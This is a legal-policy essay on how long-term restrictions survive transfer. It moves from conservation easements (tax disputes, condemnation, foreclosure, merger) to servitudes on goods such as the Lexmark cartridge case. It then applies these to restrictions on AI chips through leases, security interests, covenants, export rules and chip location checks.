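The farmer in the earlier example gave up $800,000 in land value and deducted the same amount, which saved some tax but still left the farmer poorer. In a syndicated deal, a promoter offers investors a chance to profit. The promoter forms a partnership that owns rural land, then sells investors shares in the partnership. An appraiser values the land as a future mine or housing estate, the partnership donates an easement that prohibits that development, and the investors divide the deduction.

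Few easements sell on an open market, so an appraiser has to estimate how much the easement lowers the land's value, which leaves some room for judgment. Under the regulation, the appraiser must objectively assess how likely the development was and take account of zoning, but an optimistic appraiser can still put a high value on a mine that nobody would have dug.

Oakbrook shows how wide the gap can become, although its investors had originally planned to build houses. They paid $1.7 million for 143 acres near Chattanooga in 2007. The next year, an appraiser valued an easement on 106 of those acres at $19.5 million. After a partner expressed unease, the appraiser reduced the figure to $9.5 million, still more than five times the price of the whole tract.

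An investor who pays tax at the current top federal rate of 37% saves 37 cents for each dollar deducted. An investor who puts $100,000 into a syndicate and receives $450,000 in deductions saves $166,500 in tax and profits by $66,500, even if the share of the land is worth nothing. The investor breaks even when the deduction is about 2.7 times the investment.

Congress set its limit just below that point. PKF O'Connor Davies' *Tax Court Invalidates Conservation Easement Regulation* (2024) explains that a partnership loses the entire deduction for an easement given after 29 December 2022 if the deduction would exceed 2.5 times the partners' investment. A $100,000 investment can then produce at most $250,000 in deductions, which saves $92,500 in tax. This rule does not require a court to determine what the land was worth. The law makes exceptions, including one for family partnerships.

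The cap does not apply to earlier gifts, many of which are still in litigation. According to PKF O'Connor Davies, the Tax Court's active easement cases rose from 425 in 2022 to more than 750 in 2023.

### The valuation rulings of 2026

Most of the reported decisions in 2026 went badly for the partnerships. In February, the Tax Court imposed a 40% penalty for gross overvaluation in North Donald, a syndicated deal. The National Law Review's *A Win on Fraud, a Warning on Valuation* (2026) notes that the court refused to impose the 75% fraud penalty, mainly because the partnership had disclosed the transaction on its tax return. *Tax Court Slashes $30M Deductions For Georgia Easements* (Lucero, 2026) reports that in May the court cut two deductions totaling $30 million and described the claimed values as an attempt to make "too many fast nickels".

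Two partnerships lost deductions of $26.7 million and $19.4 million in November because they had not obtained a qualified appraisal (Kostro, 2026, *Tax Court Denies Partnerships' $46.1M Easement Deductions*). Five days later, in the largest reduction of the group, the court valued an easement on 231 acres in Alabama at $325,000. The partnership had claimed $45 million but failed to prove that the land could have become a mine (Lucero, 2026, *Tax Court Slashes Easement's Value From $45M To $325K*). At the top tax rate in 2017, the year of the claim, a $45 million deduction could have saved the investors almost $18 million in tax, or about $55 for every dollar of value the court found in the easement.

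In a case about land near Los Angeles, however, the Tax Court accepted an appraisal based on the income the property could have earned, a method the IRS has often resisted. Lucero (2026) thinks the decision considerably strengthens that method (*Tax Court Nod To Income Approach Props Easement Valuation*). Another partnership has asked the Fourth Circuit to restore a deduction it lost in 2025, arguing that the Tax Court demanded more proof of the land's condition and mining value than the law requires (Lucero, 2026, *Tax Court Misread Easement Rules, 4th Circ. Told*).

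### When the deduction fails but the easement survives

A tax case determines how much the donor owes the government and does not normally change the deed, so even a donor who loses the entire deduction has usually given up the development rights for good. When the Tax Court reduced the Alabama deduction to $325,000, the investors did not get those rights back, and the holder could still stop a mine on the 231 acres.

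Some donors have tried to make their gift conditional on getting the deduction. In Graev v. Commissioner (2013), a charity that accepted an easement on a New York house promised in a side letter to return the owner's cash contribution and help remove the easement if the IRS disallowed the deduction. The Tax Court denied the deduction because the risk of disallowance was not negligible, and the promise meant that disallowance could end the easement.

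An easement can also fail after its donor has taken the deduction, as happened at Meadowood Ranch. The deduction had encouraged the donor to include a clause requiring a court's approval, but it gave the IRS no power to enforce that clause against the county. In Carpenter, the Tax Court refused the deduction because a clause let the owner and the holder end the easement by agreement, but it did not delete the clause, so they can still use it unless state law prevents them.

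The IRS also has limited time to challenge a deduction. In March 2026 it conceded a $48.3 million deduction for a Louisiana easement donated in 2018, solely because it had sent a notice too late, according to the National Law Review's *Clock Beats Commissioner* (2026). After the deadline, the IRS has little reason to look at the deed again, although the holder may have to enforce it for centuries.

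In the worked example, the holder's claim to 40% of the proceeds, or $2 million, has to come from the deed and state law. The Tax Court observed in a footnote to Valley Park Ranch that the regulation's proceeds rule governs only whether a donor may take a deduction, not how a court that extinguishes an easement must divide the money. A donor who never wanted a deduction may have left the proceeds clause out of the deed.

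## When the state takes the land or clears the title

A land trust can lose an easement even if it inspects the farm every year and refuses every bad amendment. A power company may take a strip of the land, a bank may foreclose on a mortgage older than the easement, or a county may sell the farm for unpaid tax. In some states, an easement may also lapse if nobody re-records it in time.

Governments often authorize private utilities to condemn land, and the Uniform Act does not protect easements from condemnation. McLaughlin (2017), in *Uniform Conservation Easement Act Study Committee Background Report*, notes that the drafters neither limited nor expanded the power of eminent domain and left it to each state's law.

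### A pipeline across an Ohio farm

In 2003, Ohio's Department of Agriculture recorded an easement on Arno Renner's farm, about 231 acres near Marysville. The easement was meant to protect the soil so that the land would stay mainly in farming. Two years later, the department refused to let the city lay a sewer across the farm. When Columbia Gas proposed a pipeline in 2019, the relatives who had taken over the land expected the department to refuse again.

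According to the Ohio Court of Appeals' *Columbia Gas v. Bailey* (2023), the department instead asked the company whether its project was consistent with the easement. The company said it was, and the department agreed without reviewing the exact rights the company wanted to take. The department then asked the trial court to excuse it from the hearing. Sarah Huffman, who ran the easement programme, testified that the landowners had no power to enforce the easement themselves. She also conceded that the objections to the 2005 sewer applied to the pipeline.

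The landowners therefore had to defend the easement without the holder's help. They could do so because the company had named them as defendants in its condemnation suits. They relied on the prior public use doctrine, which protects property already in public use from a body with only a general power to condemn. A court may stop the taking if the new use would destroy or nearly destroy the existing one, unless the law authorises the taking expressly or by necessary implication.

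Columbia Gas argued that preserving farmland was a "public purpose" but not a "public use". The appeals court saw no real difference between the two and held that the doctrine applied to the farm. It added that Ohio's supreme court has not allowed judges to weigh the competing uses against each other. The case therefore depended on whether the pipeline would destroy the farm's existing use, not on the town's need for gas.

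The family's soil expert, Mark Wilson, said that digging a trench would mix the soil's layers and compact the ground, so the land would permanently lose its quality as prime farmland, though he accepted that crops could still grow there. If the 75-foot-wide strip the company wanted ran for half a mile, it would cover about 4.5 acres, or 2% of the farm. Whether the pipeline would defeat the easement's purpose may depend on whether a judge considers the whole farm, where farming could continue much as before, or only the soil in the strip. The appeals court sent this question back to the trial court.

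The trial court never had to answer that question. Four days before the ruling, the Marysville Journal-Tribune's *Columbia Gas relents on line through protected farm* (2023) reported that the company had agreed to use another route. The company formally abandoned the case in May. WOSU's *One Ohio family's fight could shape future farmland preservation efforts* (2023) reports that the family drew on five children's college funds to pay for the litigation. A legal expert at the Ohio Farm Bureau told WOSU that the ruling set an important precedent for the state's more than 500 agricultural easements.

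The case is a useful but limited precedent, because the company's petitions also failed for a reason unrelated to the easement. The company had told the state's siting board that 25 feet of the strip would be temporary, then asked the trial court for a "perpetual temporary easement" over that land. Both courts treated this as bad faith. A more careful company could avoid that mistake, and the result would then depend on whether it could rebut the landowners' evidence that the pipeline would destroy the public use.

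### A power line across Maryland

The Maryland Piedmont Reliability Project is a planned 67-mile transmission line through Baltimore, Carroll and Frederick counties. PSEG, the New Jersey company that wants to build it, cannot condemn land until Maryland's Public Service Commission grants it a certificate. The litigation so far has been about surveys. Condon (2026), in *Surveys for Piedmont power line can continue, appellate court rules*, reports that on 6 August 2026 the Fourth Circuit upheld an order giving surveyors access to private land. The judges reasoned that PSEG would otherwise have "no viable path" to a certificate. The ruling does not approve the line or the taking of any land.

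The Maryland Public Service Commission's *Order on Revised Procedural Schedule* (2026), issued on 27 August, schedules evidentiary hearings for 11 to 21 May 2027 and sets a target date for a final order on the certificate 60 days later, around 20 July. The regional grid operator originally wanted the line in service by June 2027.

Carroll County (2026) defended its easements in an April brief opposing PSEG's fourth survey suit. The company wanted access to 33 tracts on which the county holds 45 conservation easements or similar instruments, most of them protecting forest. The county mainly argues that Maryland law allows only "private property" to be condemned, and that an easement owned by a county is not private property. It contrasts Maryland with North Carolina, where a statute expressly authorises the condemnation of conservation easements. It also invokes the prior public use doctrine,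 citing a Florida case.

The argument about private property would protect only easements held by public bodies. A land trust is a private charity, so PSEG could still condemn its easement on the farm next door. A donor who feared a power line might therefore want the county as a co-holder. Basignani (2026) argues that current Maryland law already lets corporate interests negate conservation easements, and explores ways for the legislature to change that law.

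Federal law can also override a public holder's rights. Romoser (2021) reports in *Divided court says New Jersey can't stop natural-gas pipeline* that the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to let private companies condemn state-owned property using federal power under the Natural Gas Act. An easement held by a state agency is also state property, so the ruling seems to leave it open to condemnation for a federally approved gas pipeline.

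Growing demand for electricity, partly from data centres, will probably bring more of these disputes. Kim's *WA utility can take land for data center power lines, judge rules* describes a court decision in Grant County, Washington, where data centres had used 37% of the power the year before. The judge held that a public utility may condemn parts of nine owners' properties for a new power line, even if it did not follow the required steps for negotiation and appraisal. The owners have appealed. Kim does not report any conservation easement on their land, but an easement that keeps houses off a farm may make it attractive to a utility trying to avoid houses.

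### Paying for what the state takes

If the state takes restricted land, it should pay for both the landowner's interest and the easement holder's. McLaughlin (2017), in *Condemning Conservation Easements*, explains that an easement is property under the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, so a condemning authority must pay adequate compensation for it. According to WeConservePA, an easement holder in Pennsylvania is also entitled to compensation for its interest, even though it does not own the land.

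Suppose the state takes all of the 200-acre farm from the earlier example, which is worth $2 million without the easement and $1.2 million with it. The owner should receive $1.2 million and the land trust $800,000, unless the deed divides the money differently, for instance under the tax regulation's proceeds formula. If the state could pay the owner $1.2 million and the trust nothing, it would save $800,000 by taking this farm instead of an identical unrestricted one, and road builders and utilities would have a financial reason to choose protected farms.

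Compensation lets the trust protect other land, although it may not find another meadow with the same wildlife or view. *Kelo, Conservation Easements, and Forever* warns that perpetual easements will probably conflict with future needs for land. Condemnation is a reasonable way to override an old restriction when an elected council decides to do it and pays the full price the land would have without the restriction. The case for condemnation is weaker when a private utility chooses the route and the easement holder, like Ohio's department, does not object.

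### Older mortgages and unpaid taxes

Suppose the farmer had borrowed $900,000 against the farm before signing the easement. If the farmer stops paying and the bank never consented to the easement, the bank can foreclose and sell the farm free of it, perhaps to the builder for $2 million.

A subordination agreement prevents this by ranking the easement ahead of the mortgage. The bank can still foreclose, but it has to sell the land as restricted farmland. At $1.2 million, the sale would repay the loan, so the bank risks little by agreeing. If the farmer owed $1.5 million, the bank would be $300,000 short and would probably want at least that much repaid before it signed. A donor who wants the federal deduction must get the lender's agreement. When a land trust buys an easement and the seller wants no deduction, the trust has to insist on subordination to protect itself.

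A buyer at a foreclosure sale may also know less than an ordinary buyer. The Maryland Code normally requires a seller to give the buyer copies of all conservation easements on the property before the contract is signed. A buyer who does not get them can cancel the contract, and every buyer must tell the easement holder about the sale within 30 days. These rules do not apply to a mortgage foreclosure. An easement that outranks the mortgage still binds the new owner, but the holder may not know that the property has changed hands.

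Unpaid property tax can threaten an easement even if no mortgage was in place when the farmer signed it. A tax lien commonly ranks ahead of older interests in the land. If the younger farmer leaves an $8,000 tax bill unpaid and the county sells the farm to collect it, state law decides whether the buyer must respect the easement. A land trust can pay the $8,000 to save an $800,000 easement, then try to recover the money from the owner, but it may not learn of the debt in time if it relies on one visit a year.

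### Lost records and common ownership

Marketable title acts spare buyers from searching centuries of land records. They generally let a buyer rely on the records from a fixed period, often thirty or forty years, and extinguish older interests that do not appear in those records. Under a forty-year act with no exception for conservation, an easement recorded in 1985 might lapse in the 2020s unless the holder recorded it again or a later deed specifically mentioned it.

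The commentary to the Uniform Act notes that laws ending old property interests unless they are re-recorded might conflict with an easement of unlimited duration, and it advises each state to consider the problem when adopting the Act. It also suggests a separate index for conservation easements, as in Massachusetts, which would make old ones easier to find. A well-run trust can keep track of the re-recording date, but a neglected easement is much more likely to lapse. That may appeal to people who worry about restrictions that have outlived their holders, although a court can't tell from a document's date whether the land still deserves protection.

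Merger can end an easement even when the holder is trying to protect the land. Under ordinary property law, nobody can hold an easement over their own land, because an owner already has the right to decide how to use it. If the land trust bought the 200-acre farm, its easement might therefore end. The trust could then sell the farm to the builder free of any restriction if it later needed money. The quitclaim deed at Meadowood Ranch also gave the same owners both the land and the easement, although there the landowners received the easement.

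Careful land trusts transfer the easement to another holder before they buy the land, or record a new easement before they sell it. Supporters of the charitable-trust theory can also argue that the two interests never merge, because the land trust owns the farm in its own right but holds the easement for the public. That argument is much less useful in a state whose courts reject the theory.

### Ninety-nine years in North Dakota

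A legislature can also prohibit perpetual easements. North Dakota limits easements to ninety-nine years, so landowners there cannot claim the federal deduction, as the Tax Court held in Wachter v. Commissioner (2014). The taxpayers argued that the chance of the restriction ending was too remote to matter. The court replied that state law made its end certain, even if distant.

The result is hard on donors. If an easement lowers a farm's value by $800,000 and the owner gets that amount back in ninety-nine years, the present value at a 4% discount rate is

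$800,000 / 1.04^99 ≈ $16,500.

On these figures, the landowner bears about 98% of the cost of a perpetual easement but loses the whole federal deduction. The time limit does benefit people living nearby in the twenty-second century, who can decide again what to do with the land without having to show that its conservation purpose has failed.

### Covenants on contaminated land

Some land is too contaminated to clean up completely at a reasonable cost. Strasser explains in *The Uniform Environmental Covenants Act* that it can make sense to combine a partial clean-up with limits on land use and a continuing duty to monitor the site. An old factory site might be safe enough for a warehouse as long as nobody digs through the clay cap, drills a well or builds houses there. If such a restriction lapsed unnoticed, future residents might drink contaminated water.

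In 2003, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which had drafted the easement act, produced a second model statute, the *Uniform Environmental Covenants Act*. It created a new interest in land, the environmental covenant, and specified which events could end it.

| Event | Conservation easement under the 1981 Act | Environmental covenant under the 2003 Act |
|---|---|---|
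| Condemnation | Depends on other state law | Can end the covenant only if the agency that signed it takes part, interested people have notice and a court finds no harm to health or the environment |
| Foreclosure of an earlier mortgage | Can end the easement unless the lender consented | Can end the covenant unless the lender subordinated its mortgage |
| Tax sale | Depends on other state law | Does not end the covenant |
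| Marketable title act | Depends on other state law | Does not end the covenant |
| Same owner and holder | Depends on other state law | Does not end the covenant |

The Maine Legislature's bill *An Act To Adopt the Uniform Environmental Covenants Act* also protects a covenant from abandonment, waiver and adverse possession, the rule that lets a long-term occupier gain rights in land. A holder would not lose the covenant by failing to enforce it for years.

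Illinois's *Public Act 095-0845* allows covenants to be condemned, but a court may end or modify one only if the agency that signed it is a party to the case. In Ohio, by contrast, the Department of Agriculture was able to leave the hearing and let the landowners argue alone. The Illinois law also makes it easier for a bank to subordinate its mortgage, because doing so does not by itself make the bank responsible for the work the covenant requires.

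Environmental covenants can safely have this extra protection partly because a public agency signs each one. If the agency decides that a covenant no longer serves its purpose, a court can end the covenant or reduce its burden. Most conservation easements have no agency in that role, so giving them the same protection would also preserve some that no longer do any good. A legislature that wanted a restriction on model weights to last could likewise list the events it must survive and name the official who may release it, although the state's own orders to the developer would need separate treatment.

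## Lexmark's printer cartridges: restrictions on goods, and what they mean for chips

Every restriction described so far applies to land. Chips are goods, and for more than a century American courts have mostly refused to let a seller's restrictions bind later buyers of goods. The leading modern case, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2017, concerned toner cartridges for office printers.

### A cartridge for one use

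Lexmark makes printers and holds patents on parts of the cartridges it sells for them. Customers could buy an unrestricted cartridge at full price or get roughly 20% off through the company's Return Program (Ropes & Gray, *Supreme Court Holds That Patent Exhaustion Applies to All Sales*, 2017). Those who took the discount signed a contract to use the cartridge only once and to transfer it only to Lexmark (Justia, *Impression Products, Inc. v. Lexmark International, Inc*, 2017).

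Lexmark also used a microchip to stop its printers from working with refilled cartridges, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. Companies known as remanufacturers bought empty cartridges from Lexmark's customers, bypassed the microchip, refilled the cartridges and sold them. Lexmark began suing over this in 2010. One remanufacturer, Impression Products, had never signed a Return Program contract.

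Lexmark could have sued its customers for breach of contract, but that would have meant pursuing many separate offices over a few dollars each, so it relied on its patents instead. A patent owner can stop anyone from making, using or selling the invention, including people who never agreed to anything. If Lexmark's patent rights in a cartridge had continued after the first sale, it could have enforced them against Impression, much as an easement can be enforced against a later owner of a farm. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, accepted Lexmark's argument that its rights continued. It reasoned that a sale normally implies permission to use and resell the item, but that a seller can withhold part of that permission by giving clear notice.

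The Supreme Court reversed. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a patent owner's decision to sell a product "exhausts all of its patent rights in that item", whatever restrictions the seller tries to impose. Taft's *Supreme Court Limits Patent Owners' Post-Sale Power Through Ruling on Exhaustion Doctrine* gives the vote as 8–0 on cartridges sold in the United States and 7–1 on those sold abroad. Roberts treated exhaustion as a limit on the patent itself, so a seller cannot avoid it by telling buyers about a restriction. Lexmark's contracts might still bind the customers who signed them, but Lexmark could not use patent law to enforce the same terms against Impression.

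Roberts gave the example of a shop that restores used cars. The shop can do business because it only has to check that its customers own their cars. If the makers of thousands of parts could each keep patent rights after the first sale, the shop would have to investigate every part. He also cited an estimate that a single smartphone might use 250,000 patented inventions.

### A novel and a patent medicine

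The Court had faced a similar question about copyright in Bobbs-Merrill v. Straus (1908). In a notice printed in the novel *The Castaway*, the publisher set the retail price at one dollar and warned that it would treat any cheaper sale as copyright infringement. Macy's, which had no contract with the publisher about the price, sold the book for 89 cents. The Court held that copyright let the publisher control its own sale of each copy but not set the price of later sales.

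Dr. Miles Medical Company, which sold medicines with secret recipes, did use contracts to set resale prices, and about 400 wholesalers and 25,000 retailers signed them. John D. Park & Sons, a wholesaler that had refused to sign, bought the medicines from dealers who had signed, then resold them for less. Dr. Miles sued Park for inducing those dealers to break their contracts. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the price agreements were unlawful restraints of trade, so Dr. Miles could not stop Park from interfering with them.

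The Court overturned Dr. Miles's strict antitrust rule in 2007, and judges now assess minimum-price agreements case by case. But the Court still shares the older dislike of restraints on resale. In Lexmark, Roberts quoted Sir Edward Coke, an English judge who wrote in 1628 that a seller's restriction on resale is void because it is "against Trade and Traffique".

### The cost of checking

Restrictions on resale can keep goods from the people who value them most. That alone doesn't explain the courts' attitude toward them, since an easement also keeps a farm from the builder who would pay most for it. But a farm buyer can find the easement in the county records, and a title search adds little to the cost of a $1.2 million purchase. Someone who buys a used cartridge has no such record to search, and wouldn't pay to search one if it existed.

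Thomas Merrill and Henry Smith developed this point in *Optimal Standardization in the Law of Property* (2000). They imagine a watch owner who sells someone the right to use the watch on Mondays only. If courts enforced that right against later owners, everyone who bought a second-hand watch would have to ask which days came with it. The two people who made the bargain have reason to consider how it affects the value of their own watch, but not the trouble it causes for buyers of other watches.

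Suppose one used chip in a thousand carries a restriction, and a buyer must spend $50 to check each chip. Buyers then spend $50,000 on checks for every restriction they find. If the restriction does less than $50,000 worth of good, society would be better off without it, even if both parties to it gain.

The burden of checking for restrictions depends heavily on the kind of good. A $50 check is half the price of a $100 cartridge but less than 0.2% of the price of a $30,000 AI chip. Data-centre chips also each have a unique identity, and buyers often order thousands at a time. A public register of restricted chips could reduce the cost of a check to almost nothing, as registers do for ships and aircraft. Merrill and Smith's argument is therefore a good reason to reject Lexmark's single-use term, but a weaker reason to reject every restriction on advanced chips.

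### The case for allowing some restrictions

Zechariah Chafee, a Harvard law professor, questioned the blanket refusal to enforce restrictions on chattels (movable goods) in *Equitable Servitudes on Chattels* (1928). He thought some of these restrictions might deserve the same treatment as restrictive covenants on land if they served a reasonable purpose and the buyer knew about them. Glen Robinson went further in *Personal Property Servitudes* (2004), arguing that the usual objections do not justify a general ban, since courts can require proper notice and use antitrust law against restrictions that harm competition.

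Lexmark's discount illustrates their case. An office that never refills its cartridges loses nothing by agreeing to use each one only once, and it saves 20%. If Lexmark cannot stop other firms from refilling discounted cartridges, it may drop the discount, and that office will pay more.

English decisions in disputes over ships partly support Chafee's position. In De Mattos v. Gibson (1858), a shipowner hired out a ship to carry coal to Suez. A lender who had taken a mortgage on the ship, knowing about the hire, then wanted to sell it. Lord Justice Knight Bruce said that someone who acquires property knowing of an earlier contract about its use should not use it in breach of that contract. The court temporarily stopped the lender, but the Lord Chancellor later refused a permanent order because the shipowner could no longer afford to complete the voyage.

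In 1926 the Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for much of the British Empire, applied the principle against someone who had bought a ship knowing that a coal company had hired it for several seasons. But the court required the person suing to still have an interest in the ship.

Justice Diplock refused to follow that decision in Port Line v. Ben Line (1958). Port Line had hired a ship for thirty months, and its owner sold it to Ben Line before the hire ended. The government requisitioned the ship during the Suez crisis, and Port Line claimed the compensation paid to Ben Line. Diplock thought the 1926 decision was wrong. Even if it was right, he said, it applied only to a buyer who actually knew of the earlier rights, and it could justify an order about the ship's use but not a payment. Another English judge revived the principle in 1979, as a remedy against buyers who knowingly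 interfere with someone else's contract.

These cases offer limited help to a steward of chips. The coal company wanted to use a particular ship it had hired, whereas a steward would want to stop someone else from using a chip and might have no interest in the chip beyond the promise itself.

### One chip, sold twice

Suppose a chip maker sells a $30,000 chip to a cloud company for $24,000, the same 20% discount that Lexmark gave. In return, the cloud company promises a steward that it will not use the chip to train any model above a stated size and will resell the chip only to someone who accepts the same terms. Two years later, the cloud company sells the chip to a dealer for $15,000 without mentioning the promise. The dealer sells it to an AI developer, which uses it to train a model above the stated size.

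The cloud company has broken its contract, but the steward would struggle to put a dollar figure on the loss, and a company short of cash may be unable to pay damages. An injunction against the cloud company would achieve nothing, because it no longer has the chip. The chip maker cannot enforce its patent rights in the chip either, because its first sale of the chip exhausted them.

Neither the dealer nor the developer promised anything. If the dealer knew about the contract and persuaded the cloud company to break it, the steward might be able to sue the dealer for interfering with the contract. Suing the developer would be harder because it bought from a dealer who had no such contract to break. In the United States, the developer could probably keep using the chip even if it had known about the original promise. In England, that knowledge might matter, but the steward would still have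 to overcome Diplock's objections.

On land, a buyer in the developer's position would normally lose, like the company that planned forty houses on the restricted farm.

### Leases and trusts

Some interests in goods do survive a sale. The simplest is ownership. If the chip maker leases the chip to the cloud company and keeps the title, the cloud company cannot sell what it does not own. The maker can normally recover the chip from the developer, whatever the developer believed. The Lexmark ruling concerned products that a patent owner had sold, so a true lease should avoid it. (Software companies make a similar move when they license copies of their programs instead of selling them.)

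Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that American states have adopted with small variations, a deal counts as a lease only if it is one in substance. If the cloud company cannot cancel the lease and the term covers the chip's whole useful life, the Code treats the transaction as a sale on credit. A seller who delivers a chip but "reserves title" until the buyer pays likewise keeps only a security interest, a lender's claim on goods as collateral. If an owner leaves goods with a merchant who then sells them to an ordinary customer, the Code protects the customer, so leasing chips to a company that also sells them would be risky.

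Leasing is also expensive for the owner. A steward that bought 100,000 chips at $30,000 each to lease out would tie up $3 billion, more than all American land trusts held in endowments and dedicated funds in 2015. A steward without that much money would have to persuade the chips' owner to apply the steward's terms.

A developer that already owns chips could instead transfer them to a trustee, who would hold legal title and have to manage them for the trust's beneficiaries or, in a charitable trust, for its public purpose. If the trustee wrongly sold the chips, a court could order a buyer who knew about the trust to return them, but a buyer who paid a fair price without notice would keep them free of the trust. Without a recorded deed to rely on, a steward would have to prove what each buyer knew.

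### A security interest and its limits

A security interest comes closest to a burden that runs with goods. Under section 9-315 of the Code, as reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Secured Party's Rights on Disposition of Collateral and in Proceeds* (2014), it continues in the collateral "notwithstanding sale, lease, license, exchange, or other disposition", unless the secured party authorised a sale free of it. The interest also extends to the proceeds, so a steward with a security interest in the chip could claim the $15,000 from the cloud company as well.

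The Code makes exceptions for some buyers. For example, a dealer's ordinary customer takes goods free of any security interest that the dealer granted to its bank. That exception would not help the AI developer in the example, because the cloud company, not the dealer, granted the interest.

But a security interest must secure the payment or performance of an obligation. The cloud company could agree to pay the steward $10,000 if anyone ever used the chip for a prohibited training run, and offer the chip as security. If the developer broke the limit, the steward could repossess the chip and sell it. If it sold for $12,000, ignoring costs, the steward would keep $10,000 and the developer would get $2,000. The next buyer could train whatever it liked, unless the steward imposed a new restriction at the sale.

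The developer could also pay the $10,000 and keep the chip. This arrangement puts a price on the prohibited use, whereas the easement holder in Lyme could have the lawn turned back into a meadow. The steward could demand a much larger sum, but American courts refuse to enforce a payment they regard as a penalty rather than a reasonable estimate of the loss.

The steward must also file a public notice, called a financing statement, to protect the interest against buyers who do not know about it. The notice normally lapses after five years unless the steward renews it, far sooner than an easement would lapse under a marketable title act. A lapse can also weaken the claim to proceeds, according to FindLaw's *Secured Party's Rights on Disposition of Collateral and in Proceeds*. If a buyer is based in another state, the steward generally has a year to file there.

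Filing offices index these notices by the debtor's name. The developer would probably search under the dealer's name and find nothing, because the steward filed under the cloud company's. Collateral can therefore already carry the kind of hidden burden that Merrill and Smith describe, and the law accepts this because lenders need protection against borrowers who sell the goods. A register indexed by chip serial number would give later buyers much better warning.

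### A covenant on the building

AI chips need a building with plenty of power and cooling, and restrictions on land are much easier to enforce than restrictions on goods. The owner of a data centre could record a covenant that prohibits training runs above a certain size on the site and lets a steward inspect it. A company that later bought or leased the building would be bound by the covenant.

The conservation-easement statutes would not cover such a covenant unless it also served a conservation purpose. In a state that still applies the old rules against rights in gross, the steward might have to own a neighbouring parcel. A court might also refuse to enforce the covenant if conditions changed so much that it no longer served its purpose.

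The larger problem is that the operator can move the chips. A site with 10,000 chips, at eight to a server, has 1,250 servers, which the operator can unplug and take by lorry to a building with no covenant. The covenant would still bind the first site, but it would no longer restrict the use of those chips. Equipment permanently attached to a building can legally become part of the land, but a server that slides out of a rack is unlikely to qualify.

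The covenant could prohibit removing the chips, and the steward could sue the site's owner for breaking that term. A buyer who already had the chips elsewhere would be in much the same position as Impression Products. The covenant may still be useful, because replacing a large site can take years.

### Export rules that follow the hardware

A government can bind people who never agreed to a restriction. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of advanced chips and can require a licence for later transfers abroad. Its interim rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended these controls and took effect on 19 November 2026.

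The rule targets Chinese companies that rent computing power from data centres in other countries. Suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold.

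This control works much like a servitude. It covers later changes in how a chip is used, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that it applies even if the person holding the chip was not party to the original deal. If the chip in the earlier example went to a Malaysian data centre and changed hands twice, the third owner could still need a licence before renting it to a Chinese developer as part of a large cluster. The control still applies if the chip is built into a foreign-made server.

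BIS also tries to address the problem of notice. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, for transactions without a licence, the supplier must warn the recipient that switching to the restricted use later will need the agency's permission. Chips already installed abroad can become subject to the rule if their use changes. Data centres already providing the restricted access have 90 days from the effective date to get a licence.

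The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that providing computing power was not itself subject to export controls, because the customer receives no hardware, software or technology. BIS had also supported a bill that would give it authority over remote access, which suggests it thought existing law might not be enough.

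Even if the courts uphold the rule, the government can withdraw it. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that covered some model weights as well as chips. Four months later a new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule repealed most of it, including the control on weights. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, and Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments. Unlike the easement holder at Meadowood Ranch, an agency has not promised a donor that it will go to court before relaxing an export control.

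### Checking where a chip is

An export condition is hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are. Smugglers often use a shell company in a third country to import chips legally, then relabel them and ship them to China, as Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. By the time an inspector arrives, the shell company may have disappeared.

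Grunewald describes a way to check a chip's location from a distance. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. The time this takes limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 kilometres away, so it cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because a busy network can delay the reply from a chip that has never moved. A chip that is switched off or disconnected does not reply.

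The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. An earlier draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), listed on-site audits and certifications by American companies as alternatives to signals from a server.

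A House committee approved the bill in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In early December, congressional leaders agreed to add it to the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which has its own provisions on remote access. Both chambers then still had to pass the defence bill, and the president had to sign it.

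Nvidia has started to impose its own checks. According to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Nvidia announced on 30 November that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI chips must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can verify where processors are. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors, and that Nvidia will also inspect some sites in person but has not disclosed any penalties.

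Nvidia can require this of its customers and can presumably refuse to supply those who do not comply. If a customer secretly resold its servers, the buyer would have made no promise to Nvidia, just as Impression had made none to Lexmark. The buyer might also disable the software, as Impression got round Lexmark's microchip. However, a chip that stopped reporting would give inspectors a reason to visit.

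## The GNU General Public Licence: a restriction that follows software, and the gap for model weights

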